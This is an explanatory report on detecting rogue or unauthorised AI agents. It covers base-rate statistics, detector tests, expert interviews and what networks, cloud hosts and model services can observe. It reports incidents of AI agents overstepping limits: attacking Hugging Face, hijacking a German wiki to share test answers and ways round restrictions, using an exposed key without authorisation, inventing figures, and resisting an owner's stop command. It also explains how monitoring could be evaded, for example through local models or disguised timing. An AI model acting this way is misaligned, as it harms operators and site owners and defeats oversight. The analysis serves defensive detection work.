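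Users had downloaded the 8,608 repositories 43.1 million times, not counting 837 repositories for which no figure was available. One user can account for many downloads, since someone who rents a new cloud server every week and downloads the same model each time adds 52 a year. The total is also modest for the site, where one ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million downloads at the time. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study of the site's full download history, counted 2.2 billion downloads across 851,000 models up to August 2025. If the two studies count downloads in the same way, modified models made up about 2 per cent of the total.

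Modified models have since become easier to make. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, Garcia, May and colleagues (2026) found 12,360 related repositories published between January 2024 and early March 2026. Of these, 3,471 held original modified models, and most of the others held compressed copies that run on ordinary computers. Modifying a model used to require some knowledge of its internals, but Heretic, a tool released in late 2025, does it with one command. The number of new originals rose from about 89 a month to about 338.

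The same study found 1,643 applications built with these models on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. General chatbots made up 37 per cent, and cybersecurity tools and document-processing software 16 per cent each. An AI classifier judged 25 per cent of the applications explicitly malicious and the other 75 per cent ambiguous, meaning they could serve lawful or harmful ends. No human checked the classifier's judgements, and the applications people publish may differ from those they keep private. But the results fit the expectation that plenty of people want a model that won't refuse to write explicit fiction or discuss software flaws.

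Running a modified model is therefore weak evidence that an instance is rogue. Most of the malicious applications presumably have someone in charge, so they are unlawful but not rogue. A rogue instance also doesn't necessarily need a modified model. Some unmodified models hardly ever refused requests in the replication tests by Air and colleagues, and a forgotten agent that drafts invoice reminders would never get a request it might refuse.

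### False alarms among a million agents

An example with invented numbers shows the effect of a low base rate. Suppose that a million agents are running and 100 of them are rogue. A detector flags 90 per cent of the rogue agents and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the legitimate ones, so it raises 90 true alarms and 9,999 false ones. Under 1 per cent of the alarms are right, and an investigator would have to examine about 112 flagged agents to find each rogue one.

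If 10,000 of the million agents are rogue, the same detector raises 9,000 true alarms and 9,900 false ones, so about 48 per cent of its alarms are correct. The table gives the results for other numbers of rogue agents.

| Rogue agents in a million | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 0% |
| 100 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
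| 10,000 | 9,000 | 9,900 | 47.6% |
| 100,000 | 90,000 | 9,000 | 90.9% |

The chance that an alarm from this detector points to a rogue agent could therefore be almost anything without a rough estimate of the base rate. The number of alarms is little help in estimating that rate when rogue agents are rare. The detector raises 10,000 alarms with no rogue agents and 10,089 with 100. An uncertainty of even a tenth of a percentage point in the false-alarm rate would hide that difference.

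The base rate also depends on whether "rogue" includes abandoned agents, since owners often abandon software. Censys tracked four business products from January 2024 to May 2026 and found that the oldest versions' share of the total barely changed, which Pogorelec takes as a sign that their owners have probably abandoned them. If owners had likewise abandoned 1 per cent of a million working agents, that would be 10,000 agents. Counting them as rogue would put the base rate in the fourth row of the table, while counting only agents that sustain or copy themselves might put it in the first or second.

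A better detector would help, but for half of its alarms to be right with 100 rogue agents in a million, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 per cent to about 0.009 per cent, or one in 11,000. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate was this low, its makers would have to test it on about 33,000 agents known to be legitimate without a single false alarm. They would also need a collection of real rogue agents to check the 90 per cent detection rate, and they do not have one.

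### Combining several signals

Investigators rarely rely on one signal, and there is a simple rule for how much each one should change their minds. It uses odds, the ratio of rogue agents to legitimate ones, and the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often a signal appears in rogue agents than in legitimate ones:

**odds after the signal = odds before the signal × likelihood ratio**

The detector in the example flags 90 per cent of rogue agents and 1 per cent of legitimate ones, so its likelihood ratio is 90. With 100 rogue agents in a million, the odds that an agent is rogue are 1 to 9,999 before an alarm and 90 to 9,999, or about 1 to 111, after one. This matches the 90 true alarms and 9,999 false ones. With 10,000 rogue agents, the odds rise from 1 to 99 to 90 to 99, slightly less than even.

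The rule can also be used to measure how weak a signal is. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 30 per cent of rogue agents and 3 per cent of legitimate ones run a modified model, giving a likelihood ratio of 10. In the population with 100 rogue agents, finding a modified model raises the odds from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 1,000. This may be useful in combination with other signals, but alone it would justify very little.

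Several signals together can be much stronger evidence than one. Two independent signals, each with a likelihood ratio of 100, multiply the odds that an agent is rogue by 10,000, which turns odds of 1 to 9,999 into about even odds. Independent here means that a legitimate agent that shows the first signal is no more likely than other legitimate agents to show the second, and that the same holds among rogue agents.

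If the two signals are fully dependent, so that every agent with one also has the other, the second leaves the odds at about 1 in 100. Real pairs of signals will usually fall between full dependence and independence. If the second signal has a likelihood ratio of only 10 among agents that already show the first, the odds come to about 1 in 10.

This kind of dependence is likely to be common. Working through the night and never pausing between steps may both look suspicious, but they have the same cause, which is that no person is at the keyboard. The bookkeeper's agent does both too. An investigator who treated the two signs as independent could become confident that an ordinary agent was rogue.

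Choosing which agents to examine works like adding a signal. Suppose people have complained about 10,000 of the million agents, including 50 of the 100 rogue ones. Running the detector on these alone would give 45 true alarms and about 100 false ones, so 31 per cent of alarms would be right. The detector is no better than before, but the complaints have already filtered out most of the lawful agents. However, the search misses the 50 rogue agents that nobody has complained about, and those might include the most careful ones.

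### A forecast of 100,000 rogue instances

Judging by numbers alone, rogue instances would be fairly easy to detect if the one detailed public forecast of their numbers is right. *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (Ånestrand, 2025) describes a scenario in which the first rogue AIs appear in mid-2026, after a developer releases the weights of a sufficiently capable model. Some people run the model with poor safeguards, and others deliberately send out copies to replicate, often with starting funds in cryptocurrency. About 100,000 rogue instances are operating by November 2026, and about a million by early 2027. In November, 70 per cent are trying to earn money, 20 per cent are conducting cyberwarfare, 7 per cent have miscellaneous goals and 3 per cent have destructive ones.

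Ånestrand defines rogue AIs as self-replicating systems that operate without human oversight. An agent that sends its earnings to the person who launched it still counts if nobody can control it. An invoice agent that its operator has forgotten would not count, because it does not copy itself. The forecast of 100,000 therefore covers a narrower group than all agents without effective control.

Open-weight models can copy themselves in tests, which is part of the scenario, but the confirmed incidents are of another kind. In the largest, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July. Two staff members of the evaluation group METR and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that roughly 700 agents had taken part over six days, according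 to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board.

These agents had broken their operator's limits, but they ran on a closed model that OpenAI could switch off. They were not running independently on rented servers. Sourbut wrote in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (October 2026) that AI systems had already broken into and out of computer systems, but that full escape remained hypothetical. There therefore appear to be no confirmed cases of the self-sustaining instances Ånestrand had in mind.

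The July incident suggests that rogue instances may appear in batches. If a flaw or careless instruction affects every copy in a large deployment, hundreds of agents can overstep in the same week. A base rate measured in a month without such an incident could therefore be far too low.

The lack of confirmed cases is stronger evidence that rogue instances are rare if someone was likely to notice them. Fortune reports that even in the British government's own trials, some agents wiped the evidence of what they had done. A small number of rogue instances on private machines could easily escape attention.

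But 100,000 rogue instances would be hard to miss. If each needed one A100, at the $1 to $2 an hour that Air and colleagues give, they would cost between $2.4 million and $4.8 million a day. Sharing servers or using cheaper hardware might cut this several times over, but somebody would still have to pay. In the scenario, most of the instances earn their money from the public, often illegally, and newspapers and governments notice within months. It is therefore very unlikely that 100,000 such instances existed in November 2026. A hundred would cost only $2,400 to $4,800 a day in total, and none of the existing counts could rule out that many.

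## Can an agent's behaviour show that nobody authorised it?

An agent's behaviour can rarely show that nobody authorised it, because authorisation depends on agreements between people, and lawful agents do nearly everything that people expect rogue ones to do. Behaviour can show that a program is probably an agent, and sometimes that the agent is doing damage. If rogue instances are as rare as they seem, a behavioural sign is useful only if it is far more common among them than among lawful agents. Most of the signs that researchers have proposed don't meet that condition.

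### The behavioural twin

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, studied the narrower problem of how an employer can find the AI agents that staff run on company laptops without approval. Security software that doesn't recognise a program by name can try to recognise it by what it does. Canale and Soulis argue that an agent's pattern of behaviour is not enough, although it seems distinctive because the agent keeps a connection open to a model and runs commands between the model's replies.

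Their argument first divides everything observable about a running program into identity and behaviour. Identity consists of strings that name a piece of software or a service, such as a product's file name, a publisher's signature or a server's address. Behaviour is everything else, including which programs start which others and the number, timing and volume of network connections. The names of general-purpose programs such as python.exe count as behaviour, because they don't reveal which product is running.

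The next premise is that an agent can have a behavioural twin, a program that behaves the same way but has a different identity. Suppose a script queries a model every few seconds and passes commands to a shell, the program that runs typed commands. If its author has it query a public index of software packages instead, it becomes an ordinary automation script that still connects at the same intervals and runs the same commands.

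In symbols, a program *p* has the observable footprint

**x(p) = (β(p), ι(p))**

where β is its behaviour and ι its identity. Programs *a* and *b* are behavioural twins when β(a) = β(b) but ι(a) ≠ ι(b). A detector *f* that uses only behaviour receives the same input for both, so f(a) = f(b). If *a* is an agent and *b* is not, the detector must either miss the agent or wrongly flag the script. More training data would not help, because the information that separates the two is not in the input.

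This result is trivial, as Canale and Soulis say. Its practical importance depends on whether twins, or near-twins, are common enough to cause trouble. Exact twins exist, because anyone can write one, but the argument doesn't establish how closely real automation resembles real agents. Canale and Soulis name two differences that a better behavioural detector might use. Models send their replies as a stream of small pieces, which gives the traffic a recognisable shape, and an agent's next command tends to follow the end of a reply. They cite earlier research in which a system identified the agent behind a sample of encrypted traffic with an F1 score of 0.866, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. They did not build such a detector themselves.

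### A test with twelve synthetic agents

Canale and Soulis tested two simple behavioural rules on one Windows laptop. They wrote 12 synthetic agents, most of which connected to a real model service with an invalid key and sent harmless commands to a shell. No model made any decisions, so the test covers the traces agents leave, not how they choose what to do. The test also included three AI components that were not agents, such as a client that queried a model but had no tools.

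The other nine programs were benign. Three were exact twins of synthetic agents, five were routine programming jobs, and one was a script that had inherited a setting meant for AI tools. The researchers ran every program five times and counted it as detected if a detector flagged it in most of its runs.

| Detector | What it looks for | Agents caught (of 12) | AI components flagged (of 3) | Benign programs flagged (of 9) |
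|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product names | File names of known AI tools | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Narrow behavioural rule | A script with an encrypted connection that has started a shell | 9 | 1 | 4 |
| Broad behavioural rule | Any program with such a connection that has started a shell | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | Behaviour together with the identity of the service and software | 12 | 3 | 0 |

Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins. They also flagged npm install, a command that many programmers use every day to download packages. On the laptop, the broad rule flagged a popular code editor and the program that draws the Windows desktop. Canale and Soulis's Agent Detector flagged none of the twins, because it first checks for signs that a program is using a model, such as a connection to a known model service.

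Its perfect score overstates how well it works, as Canale and Soulis acknowledge. They had corrected two of its rules after seeing earlier results from the same programs, and they scanned each agent within seconds of its start, when the evidence was freshest. Even so, it caught two of the 12 agents in only three of five runs. In a separate experiment with an agent that connected only now and then, it detected the agent in 15 of 40 scans. It raised no false alarms on the nine benign programs, but nine is far too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. Even if they were a random sample of ordinary software, the true rate could be as high as 28 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

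The failures of the behavioural rules are more informative than the detector's success. One twin is enough to show that a rule cannot separate an agent from a script, and the npm install case suggests that the problem also arises with software nobody designed as a twin.

### When there is no remote service to name

Agent Detector tells twins apart by identifying the remote service, but there is no remote model service to identify when an open-weight model runs on the same machine as its harness. One of the 12 synthetic agents used a stand-in for such a local model. Both behavioural rules missed this agent because they look for an encrypted connection to the outside, and it had none. Agent Detector found it because the stand-in was listening on port 11434, Ollama's default, which an operator can change in the settings.

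The detector can also recognise some inference software by the names of the files it loads, but a determined operator could probably change those too. Canale and Soulis did not design it to catch people hiding an agent. The detector missed an agent that reached a remote model through an intermediary server not in its catalogue. The behavioural rules caught that agent, but they would also have flagged an authorised agent that behaved the same way.

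Most local agents still need outside connections. The bookkeeper's agent connects to a mail server, but an ordinary script that sorts incoming messages does too, so identifying the server would not distinguish the agent from the script. Someone with full access to the machine could look for gigabytes of weights in memory, or for bursts of GPU activity followed by commands. Either would be good evidence that a model is running, but an outside investigator seldom has that access.

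### From finding an agent to finding an unauthorised one

Even a detector that found every agent would not show which ones someone had authorised. Canale and Soulis observe that an agent normally does what its user asked, with the user's rights. An employer therefore needs to know whether the tool is approved, which the agent's behaviour does not show. Agent Detector relies on the employer's list of approved tools, and without it would produce the same result for an approved agent and an unapproved one.

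The twin argument also applies to a detector that uses identity as well as behaviour. The two servers that scan a ministry's network match in both, though only one has a contract, so the detector must treat them alike.

This does not show how often rogue agents match lawful ones in practice. But Agent Detector flagged all 12 synthetic agents for reasons unrelated to who had started them. If it flags rogue and lawful agents equally often, its likelihood ratio among agents is 1, and a flag does not change the odds that an agent is rogue.

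An employer's list also approves tools rather than individual instances, so an assistant stays on the list after the employee who set it up has left. Outside the company, there is no comparable list. When Canale and Soulis scanned the laptop with administrator rights, they found two background services, belonging to Claude Desktop and OpenAI's Codex application, that run whether or not anyone is using the application, so a running process is poor evidence that a person is paying attention to it.

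### What the interviewed experts expected

Bollinger and colleagues asked what an AI system beyond human control would look like to outsiders. Over twelve weeks in the first half of 2026, they reviewed the literature and interviewed 14 specialists in fields such as security operations, AI deployment and investigation from public sources. The interviewees spoke on condition of anonymity. They list 12 observable traces: five in infrastructure, two in public records and incident reports, and five in behaviour. They rate the behavioural traces as follows.

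| Behavioural trace | Feasibility of detection | Value for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts in which users report manipulative or disobedient AI behaviour | High | High |
| Doing far more than a task requires, or applying great skill to a trivial goal | High | High |
| Plausible explanations that hide what the system is really doing | Medium | High |
| Unusual decisions, such as carrying out every stage of an attack alone | Medium | Medium |
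| Continuous activity at an inhuman pace | Medium | Low |

These ratings are expert judgements, not test results. Only three of the 14 interviewees assessed the behavioural signs in detail. All three considered an agent's outputs a more reliable sign than its timing.

Timing is easy to disguise. One of the three described a long contest in which attackers add random delays to their programs and defenders try to recognise the method of randomising. Another expected a rogue AI to work during the day and pause overnight. The third thought an agent in no hurry might not need to disguise its timing, because it could split a large task into ordinary steps whose timing looked human.

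Outputs seemed more promising because people have limited time and energy, so a human attacker who wants to disguise a program might rewrite only one function and rename a few variables. An autonomous AI might disguise the entire codebase, which would normally suggest an attacker with a government's resources. The experts would also be suspicious if an attack on something of little value showed that level of skill.

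However, this reasoning compares an autonomous AI with a person using AI for an attack, not a rogue agent with a lawful one. A machine can be thorough with little effort, so the bookkeeper's agent may check every invoice since the company was founded when a person would check only last month's. Outputs may well help to show whether a human is directing an intrusion, as the experts say, but they give little indication of whether anyone is in charge of a plainly automated agent.

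A software engineer among the 14 rejected the search for technical differences between agents and people. The engineer argued that agents increasingly use the same devices, browsers and connections as people, and that it will be "futile to try and determine the differences between them." The engineer recommended treating agents like human actors and asking whether what they produce is harmful. This is sensible advice for a defender, who has to stop an attack whoever is behind it. But the engineer's test would miss an uncontrolled agent that paid for its servers by selling harmless translations, because it doesn't check whether anyone controls the agent.

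A security engineer was similarly doubtful about automatic alarms for unusual behaviour. People had tried to build them for years, the engineer said, but "we never really succeeded at that". Human-written descriptions of known threats had worked better. Nobody can yet write such a description for self-sustaining rogue agents, because there are no confirmed examples. Records of attacks are little help, since security teams do not usually note whether an attack involved AI.

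Of the five traces, users' transcripts are the most informative about authorisation. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, examined more than 183,000 transcripts that people shared publicly between October 2025 and March 2026. According to Bollinger and colleagues, it found 698 credible incidents related to scheming, in which an AI pursues hidden goals while avoiding oversight. That is about one for every 260 transcripts, although people are presumably more likely to share a conversation when something strange happens.

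A user who posts a transcript knows what they asked for, so they can see that the system did something else. An outsider who sees only the agent's actions cannot make that comparison, and an abandoned agent has no attentive user to make it.

### Five signs and their lawful counterparts

A sign that nobody authorised an agent is weak evidence if many lawful agents show it too. Five of the most commonly suggested signs can be tested this way.

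Bollinger and colleagues give a 56-hour burst of code contributions on GitHub as an example of constant activity. A burst that long is unlikely to be one person typing, but authorised agents also work through the night, and an owner who rents a GPU by the hour has a financial reason to keep it busy. Constant activity is therefore probably about as likely from an authorised agent as from a rogue one (a likelihood ratio close to 1), and a rogue agent could make this evidence weaker by taking breaks.

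Self-copying alone is weak evidence that nobody authorised an agent. Companies routinely start extra copies of a program when demand rises, and they keep backups of the files. Canale and Soulis also describe how agents at work install packages, schedule scripts and build automations, some of which call a model and so become agents themselves. Canale and Soulis know of no measurement of how often those automations create further ones without a person involved.

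Copying itself onto a machine without the owner's consent is much stronger evidence, but of a break-in rather than a lack of human control, because criminals also spread programs this way. One expert in the Bollinger study suggested a more specific sign, which is that a rogue agent would probably repair the flaw it had exploited to enter a machine, to keep other intruders out. But the Conficker worm, which people wrote in 2008, also patched the Windows flaw through which it had entered, although the study describes this behaviour as having no direct equivalent in human attacks.

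An agent that rents servers may be doing authorised work. In CRUX, a research project described by Bollinger and colleagues, an agent built an iPhone app and published it in Apple's store at a cost of about $1,000. Partway through, without being asked, it reorganised its work to cut its running costs tenfold. Researchers had authorised the project and were paying for it, but an outsider might have thought the agent was learning to survive on its own money.

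The size of an agent's bill is also weak evidence that nobody authorised it. Bollinger and colleagues put the model costs of a highly active agent at around $75 a day, which a small business could easily spend. A stolen card would be far better evidence of wrongdoing, but that is a fact about the account, not the agent's behaviour.

**Resisting shutdown.** Operators often set up lawful programs to restart after they stop, because crashes are common. A lawful agent should also ignore a stop command from a stranger. Otherwise, a customer who owed money could avoid reminders by emailing the bookkeeper's agent and telling it to stop. Resisting shutdown is therefore evidence that nobody authorised the agent only when the person giving the command had the right to give it.

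An agent that defies its own operator is rogue by definition, as OpenClaw was when it kept deleting email after its owner told it to stop. But an outsider who sees an agent ignore a command has to know who its operator is before concluding that it is rogue.

**An agent may do far more than its task needs.** Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* describes several examples that OpenAI disclosed from its own models in 2026. One model was answering a routine question about earnings in a California county when it found an exposed access key and used it without authorisation. It failed to get the figures, so it invented some. Another model had to name all lakes above a certain size. It found the right answer, then uploaded a file to the internet so it would have a web page to cite.

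Both models had an operator, so the excess was evidence that they had overstepped, but not that they had been abandoned. Only someone who knew the question could have recognised the excess. An outsider who saw the uploaded list of lakes would have had no reason to suspect it, since publishing such a list might have been the task.

Several of these signs are also far from independent. A company that expands its use of agents will run them around the clock, start more copies and buy more compute.

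### The agents on the German wiki

In late August 2026, the researchers Sydney Von Arx, head of the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd searched the internet for unusual behaviour that could be a sign of unauthorised agents. They found a large group of agents and more than 15,000 edits on DseWiki, an old German-language wiki for programmers, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI agents hijack German website, share tactics to evade detection* (2026). The agents had turned the site into a message board. They posted under 3,700 names over six weeks, sharing test answers and ways to get round their restrictions, according to *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*.

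The agents belonged to OpenAI. The researchers' likely explanation is that OpenAI had set the agents difficult research questions and allowed them to read the web but not to post anything, and that the agents used non-standard commands to leave each other messages on old wikis that accept such edits (Satter and Seetharaman, *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*). Fortune (2026) reports that researchers believe this was a separate group from the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July. The wiki agents had permission to use the web, so they did not need to break out of a sandbox.

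These agents showed at least two of the five signs, superhuman speed and resistance to removal. When the wiki's moderator began deleting their pages in June, they created backups, and on 19 June one left a message directing other agents to a replacement page in case the original disappeared. Yet they had an operator throughout, so it would have been wrong to conclude from their behaviour that nobody was running them. They were rogue because they had gone beyond the operator's limits.

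Von Arx concluded that the posts were unauthorised, saying, "It seems extremely unlikely that OpenAI wanted them to do this." This was a judgement about what OpenAI would want, so it depended on first connecting the agents to OpenAI. The posts offered one behavioural clue, an intense interest in problems like those AI companies use for tests. Most of the other evidence was about identity. About half of the accounts had names that suggested a link to the company, such as "OpenAIResearcher", though a prankster could have chosen them, and OpenAI employees repeatedly visited the wiki after the activity. OpenAI settled the matter by acknowledging the agents on 5 September, as reported in Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026).

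The wiki's moderator could conclude from the agents' behaviour alone that the site had not authorised their posts, whatever their operator had intended. This conclusion is more limited and needs much less evidence, because people who run a site know what they allow on it. Thousands of edits about somebody else's tests were plainly not something this site allowed.

Within hours of the first report, the German AI researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Möller gave the published data to his own AI agent and told it to look for the same odd names and repeated phrases on other websites. He belongs to Swarmchasers, a volunteer group that traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high-school chemistry class, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*. Most of the finds were a handful of posts, and many had not been independently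 confirmed. The volunteers could read the agents' posts, but for most of the new sites they could not tell which company, if any, had been running the agents.

Satter and Seetharaman reviewed the work of six sets of investigators, who matched identical strings of data, similar usernames and questions on the same obscure subjects, such as cancer rates in Iowa. Their counts of additional sites ranged from about 10 to 23. Some investigators traced posts to internet addresses at Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses but that also has many other customers. Satter and Seetharaman attribute more than 10 of the sites to OpenAI's agents, while Axios describes most of the volunteers' new sites as untraced. The two reports cover overlapping but different lists, and the reporters probably also disagree about how much a shared phrase proves.

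A strange phrase shared by two posts is good evidence that they have a common source, because unrelated authors are unlikely to invent it separately, but it doesn't identify the agent's owner. Searching for such phrases also finds only agents that repeat themselves, so the volunteers would have missed an agent that used an ordinary name and new wording each time. Von Arx said of the total, "We have no idea how much is out there." The method also becomes less reliable once the phrases are public, because anyone can copy them into a new post.

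OpenAI later reviewed its agents' activity more widely. It notified dozens of organisations whose sites its agents might have misused, and it adopted the term "agent spam" for unexpected activity such as posting, according to Gândul's *Agenții AI ai OpenAI au scăpat de sub control*. Outlook India's *OpenAI's "Rogue" AI Agents Are Now Showing Up At Govt Sites* reports that the research group Transluce found similar activity involving US federal and state government systems, but cautioned that it could not clearly attribute all of it to OpenAI.

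The same search would work on agents that run open-weight models on private servers, if they also posted in public and repeated odd phrases. But the model's developer would have no record of what the agents had done, so it could not say whether an operator was behind them.

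## What can networks, hosts and compute providers see?

Internet providers, cloud hosts, model services and websites keep records that might include a rogue agent's activity. Most of these records show that a machine is using AI, or who pays for the machine, and only a few help show whether anyone controls the agent. How much an outsider can see depends largely on where the model runs. An agent that relies on a remote model sends it a request at every step, but an agent with its model on the same machine creates outside traffic only when it does something like send an email or visit a website.

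### Four observers and their records

| Observer | What it can record | What it cannot see | Facts that bear on authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet provider | Subscriber's name; addresses contacted, times and amounts of data | Content of encrypted traffic; which program sent it | Complaints about the subscriber's connection |
| Cloud host | Customer's account and payments; type of machine, hours, power and bandwidth | Content of encrypted traffic; normally, what the customer runs | Stolen card, false name, customer who no longer replies |
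| Model service | Account and payments; text of requests and replies | Whether the instructions are truthful; actions the harness does not report back | Written limits that the agent has broken; stolen access key |
| Visited website | The agent's address, any account it uses and its requests to that site | The model, the instructions and anything the agent does elsewhere | Whether the site allowed the activity |

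Most internet traffic is encrypted with TLS, so only the two ends of a connection can read it. A model service or website that an agent contacts is one of those ends and can read whatever the agent sends it. An internet provider carrying the traffic sees only the address, the time, the amount of data and often the name of the server, although Canale and Soulis note that a new standard called Encrypted Client Hello hides the server name sent in the opening message. The address alone may not identify the service, because many model services use delivery networks that serve unrelated websites from the same addresses. On the laptop that Canale and Soulis tested, their detector could link such a connection to a model service only while Windows kept the lookup of the service's name in its cache, a period of one to five minutes.

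A cloud host knows more about the customer than a network operator does. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists the records that hosts already collect for commercial reasons, including chip type, hours of use, connections between GPUs, power draw and network bandwidth. A host could probably tell from these records that a customer is running a large model. But if a bookkeeper leaves an agent running on a rented server and changes jobs, the next month's usage records will look much like the previous month's.

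The model service has the most detailed records because it receives the agent's instructions, its chosen actions and their results as text. An investigator could use these records to check whether an agent had kept to its written limits. However, Bollinger and colleagues report that some services let business customers turn off this logging entirely. The service also cannot verify claims in the instructions, such as that a ministry has agreed to a penetration test.

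Much of the evidence about authority is therefore ordinary business information. A payment from a stolen card shows that the customer had no right to the machine, whatever was running on it. A customer who ignores several messages from the host may have abandoned the agent.

### How the view changes with the machine

The same four observers see very different things in four common arrangements.

| Where the agent runs | Internet provider | Cloud host | Model service | Visited website |
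|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harness on a laptop, model at a remote service | Repeated connections to the service | Nothing about the laptop | Every request and reply | Visits from a home or office address |
| Model and harness on a rented GPU | At the operator's end, only logins and reports | Rental, GPU use and amount of traffic | Nothing | Visits from a data-centre address |
| Model and harness on a home or office machine | The agent's outside connections, and perhaps one large download | Nothing | Nothing | Visits from a home or office address |
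| Model and harness on a hijacked device | Traffic under the victim's name | The victim's account, if the device is a rented server | Nothing | Visits from the victim's address |

If the bookkeeper's harness ran on a laptop and used a remote model, the internet provider would see a connection to the model service every few seconds while the agent worked. If the bookkeeper moved the model onto the laptop, the provider would see only the connections to the mail server. Bollinger and colleagues say that a fully local agent leaves almost no traces visible from outside.

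An office network can be monitored more closely than a home one, but Canale and Soulis point out that laptops spend much of their time outside the office. Even in the office, network records show which computer contacted a model service but not which program did, so an approved assistant and an unapproved script that use the same service look alike.

When an agent runs on a hijacked device, such as a family's TV box, the records identify the device's owner, who isn't responsible for the agent. The internet provider has the family's name, so a website's complaint about the agent will be traced to them. But the family can explain that they never agreed to run an agent, which none of the four observers knows.

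### Recognising a model's traffic without reading it

Encryption hides the words of a model's reply, but it does not fully hide their lengths. A model produces its reply one token at a time, and many services send each token as soon as it is ready so that the user can start reading. TLS adds a roughly constant amount of data to each message:

**size of encrypted message = size of original message + constant**

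Someone who watches the connection can therefore record the size of each packet and the pauses between packets. These patterns tend to differ by subject and model, and a classifier can learn the differences from examples.

*Whisper Leak*, a 2025 paper by the Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or, tested whether packet sizes and timings were enough to identify conversations about the legality of money laundering. The researchers sent 28 commercial models 100 differently worded questions on the subject, each repeated 100 times, along with up to 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers on the packet sizes and timings and tested them on wordings they had not seen. For 17 of the models, the best classifier scored above 97 per cent on a measure that rewards both finding the target conversations and avoiding false alarms.

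McDonald and Bar Or also projected how classifiers would perform if only one conversation in about 10,000 concerned money laundering. For the same number of models, they estimated that a classifier could catch 5 to 20 per cent of these conversations with no false alarms. The projection rests on a small test set, which the published percentages suggest contained about 2,300 unrelated conversations. For a classifier that catches one in ten money-laundering conversations, a single false alarm in that set would have cut the projected share of correct alarms from 100 per cent to 2.3 per cent. Even with no false alarms among 2,300 conversations, the true rate could be 0.13 per cent, which would mean 13 false alarms for every 10,000 conversations and at most one correct alarm. McDonald and Bar Or recommend a conservative reading.

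Model services can also make their traffic harder to recognise. After the researchers warned them, OpenAI and Microsoft began adding text of random length to each message. On one Microsoft-hosted model, this lowered the classifier's score from 97.5 to 92.9 per cent. Sending several tokens together worked better for most of the models tested. Adding fake messages helped somewhat but doubled or tripled the traffic.

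The same kind of analysis can identify the model. For *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded 60,000 encrypted exchanges with ten open-weight models. Their classifier named the right model 97.7 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. In a similar test with 20 models, accuracy was 92.2 per cent. Rewording the prompts reduced accuracy more, from 93.2 to 69.5 per cent. In a separate experiment, a classifier identified which of ten kinds of task a team of agents was doing, such as coding or bargaining, with up to 90.7 per cent accuracy.

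In these closed tests, every recording came from a known model, and the researchers had already cut the traffic into separate exchanges. The tests did not measure whether the classifier could tell a model's traffic from a video call or a stock ticker, which an internet provider looking for agents would have to do first.

*Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes a test under somewhat more realistic conditions. Its system, AgentPrint, was trained to recognise 50 agents, and its median F1 score stayed above 0.80 when the researchers added traffic from agents outside its training set. But AgentPrint analyses the traffic between an agent and its user. An abandoned agent has no user, so it would produce little or none of this traffic.

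None of these studies tried to infer whether an agent was authorised. It is hard to see how such methods could, since an authorised agent and an unauthorised one can exchange identical messages with the model.

Traffic analysis also fails when inference stays on the machine, because no stream of tokens crosses the network. In the experiment with teams of agents, Pouryousef and colleagues ran the model locally and recorded its messages on the computer's loopback interface, an internal channel that programs on one machine use to exchange data. The patterns were clear there, but an outside observer could not have seen them.

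An operator can also run the model on a rented GPU and the harness at home. The tokens then cross the internet, and their sizes might reveal what they are even though no list of model services includes the rented server. This is a promising use of traffic analysis for open-weight models, but it would need a classifier that can distinguish model traffic from all other traffic.

### Is inference traffic the most reliable place to look?

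Bollinger and colleagues describe monitoring traffic to model services as the most reliable detection method currently available. This judgement comes from a cybersecurity director, one of four experts they interviewed about infrastructure. The director argued that a frontier model needs at least 8 to 16 GPUs, and 72 or more in some designs. Few companies can offer that, so an agent that depends on such a model must contact one of a small number of providers at every step, even if it disguises its behaviour.

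The argument holds for agents that use closed models or hosted open-weight models, but not for agents that can manage with a model small enough to run on the same machine. Qwen3.6-27B, which copied itself in the replication experiments, runs on one A100, and Air and colleagues note that each copy has no external dependencies once the transfer is complete. Monitoring connections to every model service would therefore not have detected those copies.

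Some of the experts thought such agents were too weak to worry about. In the first half of 2026, a software engineer told Bollinger and colleagues that models on consumer hardware costing under $5,000 were "really not that smart", and expected rising memory prices to push more users towards the cloud. The replication results suggest that a small model already has some of the relevant abilities, although the targets in those tests were easy.

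The better reply is that the strongest open-weight models still need many GPUs. The uncompressed weights of GLM-5.2 take up more than a terabyte, so holding them would require at least 13 H100s with 80 gigabytes each, which is in the range the director gave. Renting those GPUs would cost roughly $24,000 to $38,000 a month at the prices Air and colleagues quote. A rogue instance with little money would find it far cheaper to pay a hosting company for each request to GLM-5.2, and that company could then see what the instance was doing.

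This reply supports watching the companies that own many GPUs more than watching connections to model services, because an agent with enough money could rent the 13 GPUs and run the model on them. Its requests to the model would then stay inside the data centre, and the cloud host would see a large customer instead of a stream of prompts. Compression and better small models would also reduce the number of GPUs needed, so the chokepoint depends on prices and technical progress as well as physical limits.

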